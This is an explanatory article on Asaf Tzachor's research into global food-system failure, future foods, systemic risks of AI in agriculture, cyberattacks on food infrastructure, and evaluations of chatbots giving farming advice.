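# Asaf Tzachor on the systemic risks of AI in agriculture and food systems

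## Tzachor's career and his research on catastrophic food failure

Asaf Tzachor is an Israeli sustainability researcher who studies how the world's food supply could fail and which technologies might protect it. His main claim about artificial intelligence (AI), published with co-authors in 2022, is that it could raise farm output while making the food supply easier to disrupt on a large scale. The claim is part of his wider work on food catastrophes, most of which concerns volcanoes, climate, trade and diet and hardly mentions AI.

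Tzachor trained in resource policy, taking a master's degree in water science and policy at Oxford in 2011 and a doctorate in the engineering faculty of University College London (UCL). According to Reichman University's *Dr. Asaf Tzachor*, he was head of strategy at Israel's environment ministry, where he worked on national resilience indicators and plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions. He then did post-doctoral research on extreme environmental risks at Cambridge. The Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust, in its profile *Asaf Tzachor*, credits him with leading the work on global food security at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He was acting dean of the School of Sustainability at Reichman University in Israel from 2023 to 2025 and is now its vice dean. CSER still lists him as a research affiliate.

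CSER studies threats that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, including AI, engineered diseases, nuclear war and extreme environmental damage. Two colleagues there, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, connected Tzachor's food research to the centre's work on AI. In 2018 both helped write a scheme that classifies global catastrophes by the critical system that breaks, how the damage spreads, and why people fail to stop it. The scheme applies to harvests as well as computer networks. Both men co-wrote the 2022 paper on farm AI with Tzachor, and Avin worked with him again on a 2023 paper about AI in water systems.

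A systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads from one part of a connected system to others, or strikes many parts at once. In *A Potential Termination Event*, the columnist George Monbiot (2026) wrote during the war with Iran that the food system is fragile in the way the financial system was before the 2008 crash. He distinguishes a visible weak point, such as a fertiliser shortage after the closure of the strait of Hormuz, from the fragility of the whole system. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. For example, a farmer spreads too much fertiliser, and a fishery downstream loses its catch.

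A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms people across the world, such as a volcanic eruption that dims the sun and ruins harvests on several continents in one year. Smallholders, who farm small plots largely to feed their households and often have little capital, would suffer early in such a year. A family that loses its only field of maize may have no savings to buy expensive imported grain.

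### How food could fail on a global scale

Tzachor told Popular Science that conventional farming "has prioritized productivity over resilience" (*Maggots and algae could be the sustainable snacks of the future*). He and his co-authors make much the same complaint about other systems, most concretely about trade routes.

In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that eruptions of magnitude 3 to 6 on the volcanic explosivity index, a scale of eruption size, could cause worldwide harm because shipping lanes, submarine cables and flight routes now converge near active volcanoes. Research on such harm usually focuses on eruptions of magnitude 7 or 8, such as Tambora, a magnitude 7 eruption in 1815 whose sulphur cooled the northern hemisphere, and crops failed across Europe. Their main evidence is that Pinatubo's 1991 eruption,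 about 100 times larger than Eyjafjallajökull's in 2010, cost around $740 million in 2021 money, while Eyjafjallajökull's, which closed European airspace, cost the world economy $5 billion.

They name seven of these "pinch points". The most important for food is probably the Strait of Malacca, which carries 40% of global trade each year and lies close to several Indonesian volcanoes. The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, has already had a similar disruption. In 2006 an earthquake set off underwater landslides there that cut nine cables, and eleven ships needed 49 days to repair them.

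This comment is short and deals with food only through trade routes, and a loss of $5 billion is far short of a global catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?*, a later paper on regional resilience, links the direct damage from ash, mudflows and lava largely to the volume of magma, and so mostly to eruptions of magnitude 7 and 8. That is compatible with the comment, because Mani and colleagues are concerned with what follows when a port or a cable fails. But their recent examples are of lost money and internet access, and none involves lost food.

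Food has a larger part in a climate paper that Tzachor wrote with six others the same year. Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, thought that talk of climate collapse lacked a credible mechanism, and they used the 2018 scheme to look for one. Their worked example is a loop they call a "global systems death spiral". As ecosystems decline, farms lose pollinators and fertile soil, and harvests fall. Food shortages contribute to conflict and state failure. Failing states stop protecting land and wildlife, so ecosystems decline further and harvests fall again.

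One objection is that crop yields have risen much faster than warming is likely to cut them, so a hotter world could still grow more food than today's. The authors accept that output has risen dramatically, but they worry about sudden worldwide disruption, which could happen even while average output rises. The step from hunger to war is the weaker part of the loop, since the authors themselves report that quantitative studies of climate and violence have produced mixed results. They give no probability for the spiral and present it as one plausible scenario. Some empirical work came later. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, point to a study of one climate cascade by Catherine Richards (a frequent co-author of Tzachor's), Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood.

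In 2025 a group of nine researchers, Tzachor among them, gave the danger a name and a rough size. Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, use "global catastrophic food failure" for a shortage that overwhelms the ability of governments and companies to respond. It would begin quickly, last for several years and reduce the global food supply by 5 to 10% or more. Their short survey of the research describes four routes to it:

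- Soot, sulphur or dust blocks sunlight after a nuclear war, a Tambora-scale eruption or an asteroid impact, and farming collapses almost entirely.
- Extreme weather hits several major growing regions in the same season and cuts yields by more than 10%.
- The Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards shut down, which could eliminate half of the zones where wheat and maize grow.
- Trade in fertiliser, fuel and machinery breaks down, and production of staple crops falls by up to 40%.

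Wescombe and colleagues cite forecasts that a large climate-changing eruption, a nuclear war and a collapse of the Atlantic currents each have a more than 10% chance of happening this century. The odds of famine would also depend on how severe the event was, how much food was in store and what governments did. In a plain-language summary, Wescombe and colleagues also list AI among the possible causes, though none of the four routes is specific to it.

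Historical crop data support part of this. In *The largest crop production shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, added up the calories in each country's main crops for every year from 1961 to 2023. They fitted a smooth trend to each series and counted a shock when output fell below both the trend and the previous year's figure. The worst loss averaged 29% across countries and was 80% in Botswana. Losses above 5% hit at least one continent every 1.8 years on average, but global production fell that far only once in the 63 years.

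No catastrophic food failure in Wescombe's sense has occurred since 1961. A loss at the bottom of the 5 to 10% range has therefore happened once without causing one, which suggests that a dangerous loss would be much larger or last longer. Jehn and colleagues credit trade with much of the success of recent decades, but they note that a few countries dominate it: Russia for wheat, the United States for maize, and Brazil for soy. If production stopped, the world's stocks would last just under a year. The record is also short, starting just after the great Chinese famine, and it includes no eruption like Tambora's.

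### Future foods as a safeguard

Tzachor's proposed remedy is to grow part of the human diet where weather and pests cannot reach it. He argued for this with Catherine Richards and Lauren Holt in "Future foods for risk-resilient diets", a four-page article in *Nature Food* in 2021. Their "future foods" are microalgae such as spirulina and chlorella, insect larvae, sugar kelp, protein from fungi (mycoprotein) and a few others. The three analysed around 500 published papers on ways of producing these foods, according to the University of Cambridge in *Kelp, maggots and mycoprotein among future foods that must be mass-farmed*.

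Chlorella, for example, grows in a photobioreactor, a closed vessel with a light source. Droughts and locust swarms outside do not affect it, and the grower controls the conditions and keeps contaminants out. A farm consists of many such units. TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, explains in its summary of the article that this modular design lets growers expand by adding units and limits the harm when one fails. The units are also compact enough for a city or a remote island to run its own. Tzachor and his co-authors call a supply built from many local producers a "polycentric food network", and its short supply chains would leave people less exposed to closed borders and blocked ports.

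Some foods on the list have less of this protection than others. Kelp grows in the sea, and fly larvae need feed. Tzachor would give the larvae organic waste, which is sensible in normal times, but there would be less of it in a famine. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review of ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) expect a tripling of food prices to cut post-harvest waste from 24–29% of food to about 6–10%.

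The publicity for the article went further than Tzachor did. The University of Cambridge announced that, in the researchers' view, farming these foods could eradicate global malnutrition. CSER wrote more modestly that they could "ease the burden of malnutrition". Tzachor told Popular Science that people would still rely on vegetables, fruits and legumes from conventional farms, with future foods as a supplement. It is fairer to judge the proposal by whether these foods can supply some protein, iron and B vitamins, a far smaller task than replacing grain.

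Insects have struggled even by that standard. The French company Ÿnsect raised over €600 million to farm them in large automated plants. AgTechNavigator reported in *Ÿnsect's collapse raises big questions* (2025) that the model proved too costly to scale and that a court ordered the company's liquidation in December 2025. Dustin Crummett, who directs the Insect Institute, told AgFunderNews (*Judicial liquidation for Ÿnsect as insect farming sector 'struggles to become competitive'*) that insects cost at least twice as much as the feed they compete with and that few people want to eat them. Tzachor foresaw this reluctance and suggested grinding larvae into pasta, burgers and energy bars, but low acceptance remains a problem for the industry. Ÿnsect's plants did not resemble small local units, so its failure is weaker evidence against them. However, the smaller insect farms that AgTechNavigator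 describes as the alternative focus on animal feed and soil health, so they would feed people only indirectly.

The figures for microbes are more encouraging. *Industrial-scale biotech production of proteins and vitamins economically viable*, published by the University of Tübingen in August 2026, describes a design in which bacteria turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into acetate and baker's yeast turns the acetate into protein. By the researchers' calculation, one plant could meet the folic acid needs of 5.6 million people and 5% of their protein needs. It would pay for itself in five years if the yeast sold for $20 a kilogram. People living on the protein would need a purified version, with a minimum price of $14.24 a kilogram. A separate review, *Power-to-Protein*, puts microbial protein at only about €1 a kilogram, so estimates vary widely. The Tübingen figures come from a model of an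 unbuilt plant, but they fit Tzachor's idea of a supplement well.

In the Tübingen model, the price of electricity affects the price of the food more than any other factor, and energy use is a problem for closed systems generally. Tzachor told TED in *Insects, fungi and algae* (2021) that the facilities use so much energy that they could add to greenhouse gas emissions unless they run on renewable power. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the best microalgae systems turn electricity into food calories at about 2% efficiency, compared with more than 10% for bacteria that feed on hydrogen. At 2%, producing a person's daily 2,100 kilocalories would take roughly 120 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or a continuous supply of about five kilowatts. A sky full of soot would reduce the output of solar panels but not of geothermal power, which Tzachor has studied as an energy source for spirulina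 farms in Iceland.

Dependence on the grid is the more serious problem because it could undermine the purpose of these foods. García Martínez and colleagues consider what would happen if a solar storm, a nuclear pulse, a coordinated cyberattack or an extreme pandemic disabled electricity and industry around the world. Conventional farms would lose fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and the review cites estimates that yields would fall by 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for maize. Photobioreactors would fare worse, and García Martínez and colleagues do not consider current designs resilient to such a loss. Two of the review's four authors, Juan García Martínez and David Denkenberger, wrote the 2025 paper on food failure with Tzachor.

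Seaweed does much better in the same review. Growers need little more than ropes, buoys, anchors, boats and a great deal of labour. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that, after a catastrophe that blocked the sun, growers could produce up to 250 million tonnes of dried seaweed a year, enough for about 10% of human calorie needs, at 50 cents a kilogram or less. Its iodine limits how much untreated seaweed people can safely eat, and drying, which accounts for about half the cost, would be harder without industry. Even so, seaweed may be the item on Tzachor's list most likely to survive a long power failure, because it grows in open water with the simplest equipment.

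## How AI could make farming fail on a large scale: the 2022 argument

In *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* (2022), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues expect AI to help farmers diagnose plant disease, apply chemicals more precisely and get advice suited to their own land. They worry about what else it might do once many farms use it. Two of the five authors, Medha Devare and Brian King, came from CGIAR, a global consortium of agricultural research institutes. The article is a peer-reviewed perspective that argues a position and reports no experiment.

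The argument starts from the record of earlier farm technology. New crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides raised harvests for more than a century. They also contributed to soil erosion and water pollution, and over 75% of crop genetic diversity disappeared as farmers planted a small number of varieties. Owners of small plots often could not afford machinery, so fewer people came to own the land. Tzachor and colleagues blame these harms on a failure to anticipate the technology's effects, and they expect AI to cause similar harms unless people look for problems in advance.

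This history is good evidence for slow harms such as pollution, because farms have much the same incentives whether or not they use AI. It is weaker evidence for sudden failures, because a fault in one tractor did not disable tractors across the country.

In the press text that AIhub published as *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022), Tzachor said that "no-one seems to have asked" whether deploying farm AI quickly carries risks. That is an overstatement, because the paper cites a 2020 study of cyberattacks on smart farms and a 2019 review of social research on digital farming.

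### Data that leave out poor farmers

A machine-learning (ML) model finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have studied wheat, rice and maize for decades but have spent much less time on cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter most to the poorest growers. Typical datasets also contain little on mixed cropping, such as growing food under trees or grazing animals among them. Even where good data exist, institutes store them in different formats, so developers struggle to combine them.

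A model trained on such data may serve a cassava grower badly. For example, it might treat the beans between two rows of maize as weeds. Tzachor and colleagues expect farmers who receive poor advice to lose trust in digital extension services, which bring farming advice and research findings to growers, and eventually they expect food security to suffer. (Tzachor later helped to test a chatbot's farming advice for errors.)

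This is plausible for a single household, but it seems unlikely to cause failure on a large scale, because it works slowly and a farmer who gives up on a bad tool can usually go back to the old methods. The danger would be greater if a government had by then replaced its human advisers with software.

### Narrow goals and unequal adoption

AI can also do harm when it works as intended. AIhub describes a system designed only to maximise short-term crop yield. It overuses fertiliser, the soil erodes over the years, and nitrogen pollutes the surrounding waterways.

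An example with invented figures, not taken from the paper, shows how this happens. Suppose a dose of fertiliser earns a farm 10 in extra crops and costs it 6, for a profit of 4. Run-off from the field does 8 of damage to a fishery downstream, so society as a whole loses 4 (10 − 6 − 8 = −4). A model that maximises the farm's profit will still recommend the fertiliser, because its calculation leaves out the fishery's loss. If the farmer had to pay for the damage, or if the designers included it in the model's goal, the model would not recommend the dose.

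Profit-seeking farmers already overuse fertiliser without AI, and one could object that precise application should reduce run-off because wasted fertiliser costs them money. A profit-maximising model would indeed cut any fertiliser that did nothing for the crop, but it would keep the dose in the example, which is profitable. Tzachor's best reply would be that a good model would find profitable but harmful doses that farmers had overlooked and recommend them to every customer. However, a regulator could then correct many farms at once by making the vendor change the model's goal.

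The paper emphasises yield more than profit. A model optimised only for yield might recommend fertiliser that costs more than the extra crop is worth, but the farmer would lose money and have a reason to complain. A mistake that made the farmer money but harmed a neighbour would probably last longer.

More than 98 million children work in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock. Tzachor and colleagues also warn that an AI system that does not account for who does the work could help sustain these children's exploitation. It might, for instance, recommend a crop that is profitable only because children pick it without pay.

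The benefits are also likely to be unequal. Of the world's roughly 570 million farms, 475 million are small, and their owners often have poor internet access. Large commercial farms led in adopting earlier technologies, and Tzachor and colleagues expect the same with AI. Smallholders who do adopt AI may come to depend on proprietary systems they do not fully understand.

More recent evidence slightly complicates the forecast that smallholders will miss out. Sivesind (2026), in *Perishable Security*, describes guidance for small and medium-sized food businesses from the Food and Ag-ISAC, an American body through which food companies share information about cyber threats. These businesses are adopting cheap AI tools to manage logistics, but they have difficulty using AI safely and often release AI-built software before securing it. However, a feed supplier with an office and broadband is in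 a very different position from a subsistence farmer, and the forecast about smallholders still rests mainly on what happened with earlier technology.

If it is correct, it also weakens the case for a worldwide failure, because a farm without AI cannot suffer a direct AI failure. But its owners could still go hungry if a fault on most large US maize farms raised the price of grain elsewhere.

### One error on many farms

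In their 2022 paper, Tzachor and colleagues expect commercial farmers to rely on a small number of machine learning platforms, which would become "centralized points of failure". An attacker might lock a company's files and demand a ransom, flood its servers with traffic, or interfere with self-driving tractors and sprayers. AIhub also mentions dataset poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

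An accident could have the same effect. Many large farms plant a single variety over a wide area. If the same algorithms controlled watering, fertilising and inspection across all of it, one model error or badly calibrated sensor could lead to too much fertiliser everywhere, damage the soil's microbes and cause crops to fail across a region.

A second invented example, also not in the paper, shows why shared errors are worse than separate ones. Take 100 farms of equal size, each with a 5% chance that its AI model ruins the crop in a given season. On average 5% of the farms fail, however their failures are related. What changes is how far a season can depart from that average. Let *p* be each farm's chance of failure, *n* the number of farms and *r* the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. The variance of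 the share that fails is then

*p*(1 − *p*)[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. In percentage points it comes to:

| Correlation *r* | 100 farms | 1 million farms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

When the 100 farms fail independently, 15 or more are lost in the same season about once in 7,000 years. When they always fail together, all 100 are lost in one season out of 20. Grain stores and trade can cover a steady loss of 5% far more easily than a total loss. The right-hand column matters more for a world food supply. Adding farms almost removes the variation in the share lost when failures are independent, but does very little if they are even modestly correlated.

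The example leaves out the main argument in favour of farm AI, which is that it could make failure rarer. Suppose a shared model cut each farm's chance of failure from 5% to 1% but made all the farms fail together. The average loss would fall by four-fifths, but one season in 100 would produce nothing. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much food is in store, how many other farms use something different, and how correlated failures were before, since neighbouring farms already share droughts and pests. Nobody has measured *r* for farm AI, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe depends heavily on the value of *r*.

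Tzachor and colleagues also worry about speed. In financial markets, trading programs have reacted to one another so fast that prices collapsed before people could step in, an event known as a flash crash. In farming, this concern applies more to robot sprayers, which can treat a whole field with the wrong chemical in an afternoon, and to the storage and transport of fresh food than to fertiliser or irrigation. Crops grow over months, so a farmer would seem to have plenty of time to notice a mistake in feeding or watering them.

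### What farms actually share

The paper's examples of shared platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are poorly chosen. Both are libraries of ready-made code that developers use to build ML models. A company downloads a copy and runs the finished model on its own or rented computers, so existing farm software would keep running if the libraries' developers stopped work.

A flaw in a popular software library ends up in many products, and an attacker who hid malicious code in an update could reach every company that installed it. But companies install updates at different times and build different models with the same code, so the correlation between their failures would probably be well below 1.

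Companies that stay connected to farms after the sale are better candidates for a single point of failure than the libraries. A machinery maker that can update every tractor it has sold could also disable them all by mistake in harvest week. A cloud host, which rents computers to many businesses, could take several competing farm products offline at once. Johnson reports in *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* that the Food and Ag-ISAC expects more attacks in which criminals target the underlying infrastructure and disable hundreds of virtual machines together. An advice vendor's errors might last longest, because the machines would appear to be working normally. Applying the 2022 argument to these companies instead of the libraries leaves most of it intact and makes it easier to test.

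The paper's two real incidents have a different weakness, which is that neither attack targeted AI. In 2021 a cyberattack on JBS, the world's largest meat processor, disrupted its plants in Australia and North America. The same year, ransomware attackers demanded $5.9 million from NEW Cooperative, which provides feed grain for 11 million farm animals in the United States. Both attacks hit ordinary company computers, and Tzachor and colleagues present them only as an early sign of what digital technology could bring. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Actors Targeting the Food and Agriculture Sector with Ransomware Attacks* supports that reading, since it warns that smart, connected equipment gives attackers more ways in. Even so, the attacks mainly show how concentrated the industry already was, and they don't establish how much AI would add to the danger.

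The closest thing to a test came one night in October 2026, when attackers remotely switched on the defrost function of fridges in hundreds of French supermarkets. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reported that the attack hit about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. Temperatures rose to 50°C and millions of euros' worth of food spoiled, according to Buckingham (2026), in *French supermarket fridges cyber attack*. Early reports blamed controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, but the French cybersecurity agency also named the Copeland and Dixell brands, as Zorz (2026) noted in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*.

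That second wave came three weeks later. Coker (2026), in *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*, counted at least nine affected countries, and CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* reported more than 100 affected stores. No one has claimed responsibility.

The reports do not suggest that the controllers used AI, but otherwise the attacks fit the 2022 argument well. Competing retailers lost food on the same night because they had bought the same equipment. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had warned of three weaknesses in Danfoss controllers in a 2025 advisory. Researchers at the security company Claroty later found more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet, and showed that a hacked one could stop cooling while reporting normal temperatures to staff. People monitoring the display would not notice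 such a fault, so safeguards that rely on them could fail. It is unclear whether the attackers used the flaws in the advisory.

The damage was also limited, partly for reasons the formula would predict. The Swedish chain Ica told reporters that the attack reached only a few of its shops, which connected to the internet outside its central network. A Belgian refrigeration company said that most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. Such differences in how businesses connect lower the correlation. The spoiled stock was a tiny part of Europe's food, far below the 5% of world supply that Wescombe and colleagues use as the threshold for catastrophe.

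In November CISA, the FBI and three American government departments, including Agriculture, urged food companies to use strong authentication, update their systems and remove unnecessary remote access. Inklebarger (2026), in *It’s time to get serious about cyber security*, summed up the message for retailers as checking their passwords. These ordinary precautions would also protect AI-controlled equipment.

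### Who attacks the food sector

Ransomware is much more common than sabotage. The Food and Ag-ISAC recorded 206 ransomware attacks on food and farming in 2024 and 265 in 2025, a rise of 29%. Its count for all sectors rose by 82%, from 3,508 to 6,377, partly because it had become better at tracking attacks. Food and farming's share of the total therefore fell from about 5.9% to 4.2%. The Record reported that 84 of the 2025 attacks on the sector came in the first quarter, more than double the number a year earlier. The average for the remaining three quarters was about 60 per quarter.

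These figures give little sign that criminals are singling out food. The Food and Ag-ISAC thinks the most active groups were probably looking for "victims of opportunity", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The group Cl0p is an exception, with more than 9% of its attacks on food and agriculture. A single attack can still stop production. In July 2026 ransomware forced Coca-Cola to suspend American operations at its dairy subsidiary Fairlife, as Eastlake (2026) reported in *Coca-Cola confirms cyberattack as Fairlife operations halted*.

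The attackers' motive matters for the 2022 argument. A gang that wants a ransom needs only one victim who can pay, and has little interest in causing a shortage. Someone who wants to disrupt the food supply would look for equipment that many companies share. Coker reported that the EU's agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, called the fridge attacks a deliberate attempt to cause such disruption, although investigators had not confirmed who was behind them. If Hansen is right, the number of ransomware attacks is a poor guide to the risk that worries Tzachor.

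AI may also help attackers, which the 2022 paper discusses only briefly. Claroty's chief technology officer, Amir Preminger, said after the November attacks that AI lets intruders scan networks quickly for weak points. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre strongly expects AI-powered malware to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. AI-assisted attacks could harm even a farm or dairy that uses no AI itself.

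### Water systems and electronic waste

Richards, Tzachor and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to water in *Rewards, risks and responsible deployment of artificial intelligence in water systems*. About a quarter of the world's people lack clean water and about half lack sanitation services. AI could help utilities run treatment plants, manage demand and respond to emergencies. But a design error, malfunction or cyberattack could compromise a whole water system, and the failure could spread to energy and food. The researchers recommend filling gaps in basic infrastructure and digital skills, building institutions and technology that make AI trustworthy, and ranking possible uses by benefit and risk.

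Single points of failure are a more plausible worry for water than for farming. A town usually has one water network, and its residents cannot switch to another when it fails. Farms on the same supply would lose irrigation together, whatever software they used.

A later paper that Tzachor co-authored covers a side effect of AI that isn't specific to food. *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much waste will come from discarded computer equipment used for generative AI, especially large language models. It uses demand for computing power to calculate how much hardware will enter use and later become waste. The total for 2020 to 2030 is between 1.2 and 5.0 million tons, depending on how AI develops. Tzachor told Frontline that the amount could reach 2.5 million tons a year by 2030 if nobody acted to reduce it.

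Unlike the 2022 paper, this one quantifies the harm. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*, Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, judged the conclusions well supported by the best public data. Tzachor told Physics World that limits on chip imports and the rapid replacement of servers to cut running costs could make the problem worse. As in the fertiliser example, an operator who replaces a working server saves money, while other people live with the waste. Wang and colleagues calculate that reuse, recycling and similar measures could cut the total waste by 16% to 86%.

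## Tests of chatbots as advisers to farmers

The warning about bad advice was one of the less dramatic claims in the 2022 paper and one of the easiest to test. Tzachor and some of the same co-authors tested it a year later by giving a chatbot the work of an extension officer. An officer might identify a pest on a maize leaf or show a village how to store grain without chemicals, and farmers can return with questions if the advice does not work.

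Many smallholders never see an extension officer. *Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, puts the recommended ratio at about one officer to 500 farmers, but the actual ratio in many countries is closer to one to 5,000. At four visits every working day, an officer responsible for 5,000 farmers would need about five years to see each of them once. Salaries take most of the budget, which leaves little for travel or training.

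The shortage of farm advisers is worst for the people who most need help. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that government agents in India reach only 10% of farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. Seed and pesticide dealers provide some of the missing advice, but they profit from what they recommend. In Nigeria, the setting for part of Tzachor's test, fewer than one farmer in ten can expect timely personal advice during a growing season, according to Africa Sustainability Matters' *Nigeria’s digital agriculture push aims to transform extension services*.

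### The 2023 test and two accounts of it

In *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues asked whether a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language, could help advise farmers. Koo, Devare and King, three of the eight authors, described the hoped-for gains in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, written for the food-policy institute IFPRI. An LLM could find relevant research and explain it simply in a farmer's own language. It could also fit its advice to one farm, whereas most extension services offer a standard package for a whole crop and region.

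The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, about cassava in Nigeria and about fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae devastate maize. Some of the answers on controlling weeds in cassava were too generic and left out the best practice for each stage of the crop's growth. Others recommended materials that a smallholder might not be able to afford. Koo and colleagues call the test a "quick experiment" and give neither the number of questions nor a scoring method, so an error rate can't be calculated from their account. CGIAR's catalogue entry for the paper lists an author correction but doesn't describe it.

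The researchers concluded that the answers were "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful". Reichman University made the study sound far more alarming when it publicised it in May 2024 under the title *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises*, giving wrong herbicide timing as an example of the danger. In the announcement, Tzachor referred to "errors, uncertainties, and estimates that farming cannot tolerate".

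Both accounts may describe the same omission. A herbicide recommendation that leaves out the growth stage may contain no false statement, but a farmer who guesses the stage may spray at the wrong time and lose the crop. This would reconcile them on crop losses but not on food crises, since a test of a chatbot's answers provides no evidence about those. Some later researchers have adopted the harsher account. *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* cites the study as a warning against "confidently wrong, context-free output".

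The 2023 paper proposes an idealised design process in which human experts in AI and in small-scale farming help to shape and check the advice. Koo and colleagues add that developers should design the service around farmers' needs, institutes should make their data easier to find and reuse, and farmers and officers should learn what LLMs get wrong.

A small test can show that a fault exists, but it can't give a precise estimate of how common the fault is. If a chatbot answered 30 randomly chosen questions without a fault, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Much stronger models have also replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the older models' answers are now mainly useful as a record of faults to look for.

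### Later tests

The next test in Nigeria favoured the chatbot. Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024), in *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers’ questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, collected 32 questions from rice farmers in Kano State and gave them to ChatGPT and to six extension officers. Four evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers significantly higher for quality and local relevance, as De Clercq, Nehring and colleagues (2024) noted in *Large language models can help boost food production*. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because an answer can be too generic for a cassava grower and still be better than the local officer's. For a farmer choosing between the two, the comparison with the officer is more useful.

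Weed control has remained difficult for chatbots. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, an undated American test, four weed scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that draws on university extension material. They rated each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT came first with 60% of the available points. This is an average rating of 1.8, just below "good", though GROW compares it to a D-minus. On herbicide labels, the three commercial chatbots scored only 19% to 33%, and ExtensionBot 43%. These answers were often incomplete rather than false. For example, all four chatbots correctly said that farmers can use the herbicide clethodim in alfalfa, but none told the user to read the label. Koo and colleagues described a similar fault in answers about cassava.

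More recent tests have had better results. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) asked several LLMs 114 questions that agronomists in Kenya and India had selected or checked. Agronomists rated the answers very highly, with no statistically significant difference between models. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) describes how a University of Nebraska–Lincoln group let ChatGPT-4o manage a plot in a farming competition. The plot's yield was above average and in the top third of competitors. The model had good data on soil, weather and past performance, which few smallholders could supply.

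A chatbot whose written answers are rated highly may still have the faults found in 2023. As Collis and colleagues point out, the right answer often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already used, and which products are available and affordable. An agronomist who sees only the question cannot check any of this. The Nebraska test is stronger because its result came from the crop itself, but it covered only one plot.

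### From a ruined field to a food crisis

In July 2026 Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in China's Anhui province, asked a chatbot for a plan to control weeds and pests, and sprayed his sesame by drone as it recommended. He had distrusted AI at first but came to consult it daily, according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026). Most of the crop had withered by the day after he sprayed, the kind of loss that Reichman University had warned about.

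The mixture included fomesafen, a herbicide that is unsuitable for spraying over a whole sesame field, as technicians explained in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant. The field covered 150 mu, or about 25 acres, though some translated headlines wrongly gave its size as 150 acres. Nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot Wu used.

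The 2022 paper predicted that bad advice would make farmers lose trust in digital services. Wu's case suggests another danger, because he stopped checking the advice after a year in which it was apparently good. A chatbot that is usually right could therefore do more damage with its rare mistakes than one that farmers already doubt.

A food crisis would require many farmers to follow the same bad advice in the same season, without a neighbour, dealer or officer catching the mistake. Suppose that 30% of a country's farmers use one chatbot, a tenth of those ask about a certain herbicide, and half of those who ask follow the answer. If 5% of the answers ruin the crop and all farms are the same size, the country loses 0.075% of its harvest. If a shared fault makes every answer ruin the crop, it loses 1.5%. Stocks and imports could normally cover a loss of that size, though it would be terrible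 for the families involved.

Bad advice is more likely to be corrected if the damage appears quickly. Wu's seedlings died overnight, so a warning could have reached other sesame growers within days. Advice to plant at the wrong time or use too little fertiliser might look harmless until harvest, when all the farmers who had followed it would discover the mistake at once. Errors that take this long to appear are probably a more serious risk to a country's food supply than those that appear quickly.

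### Who is liable for bad advice

Tzachor argued in the university's 2024 release that critics discuss inaccuracies but rarely consider how these affect vulnerable people such as smallholders. He added that the question of who is responsible for safe use "remains largely unexamined". This seems right, and it is a stronger point than the headline because it does not depend on a national crisis. A family can lose a year's income even if the national harvest hardly changes.

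A Chinese court has since examined part of the question in a case unrelated to farming. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reported that a chatbot gave a man named Liang the wrong location for a university campus and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise and the developer had warned users about errors.

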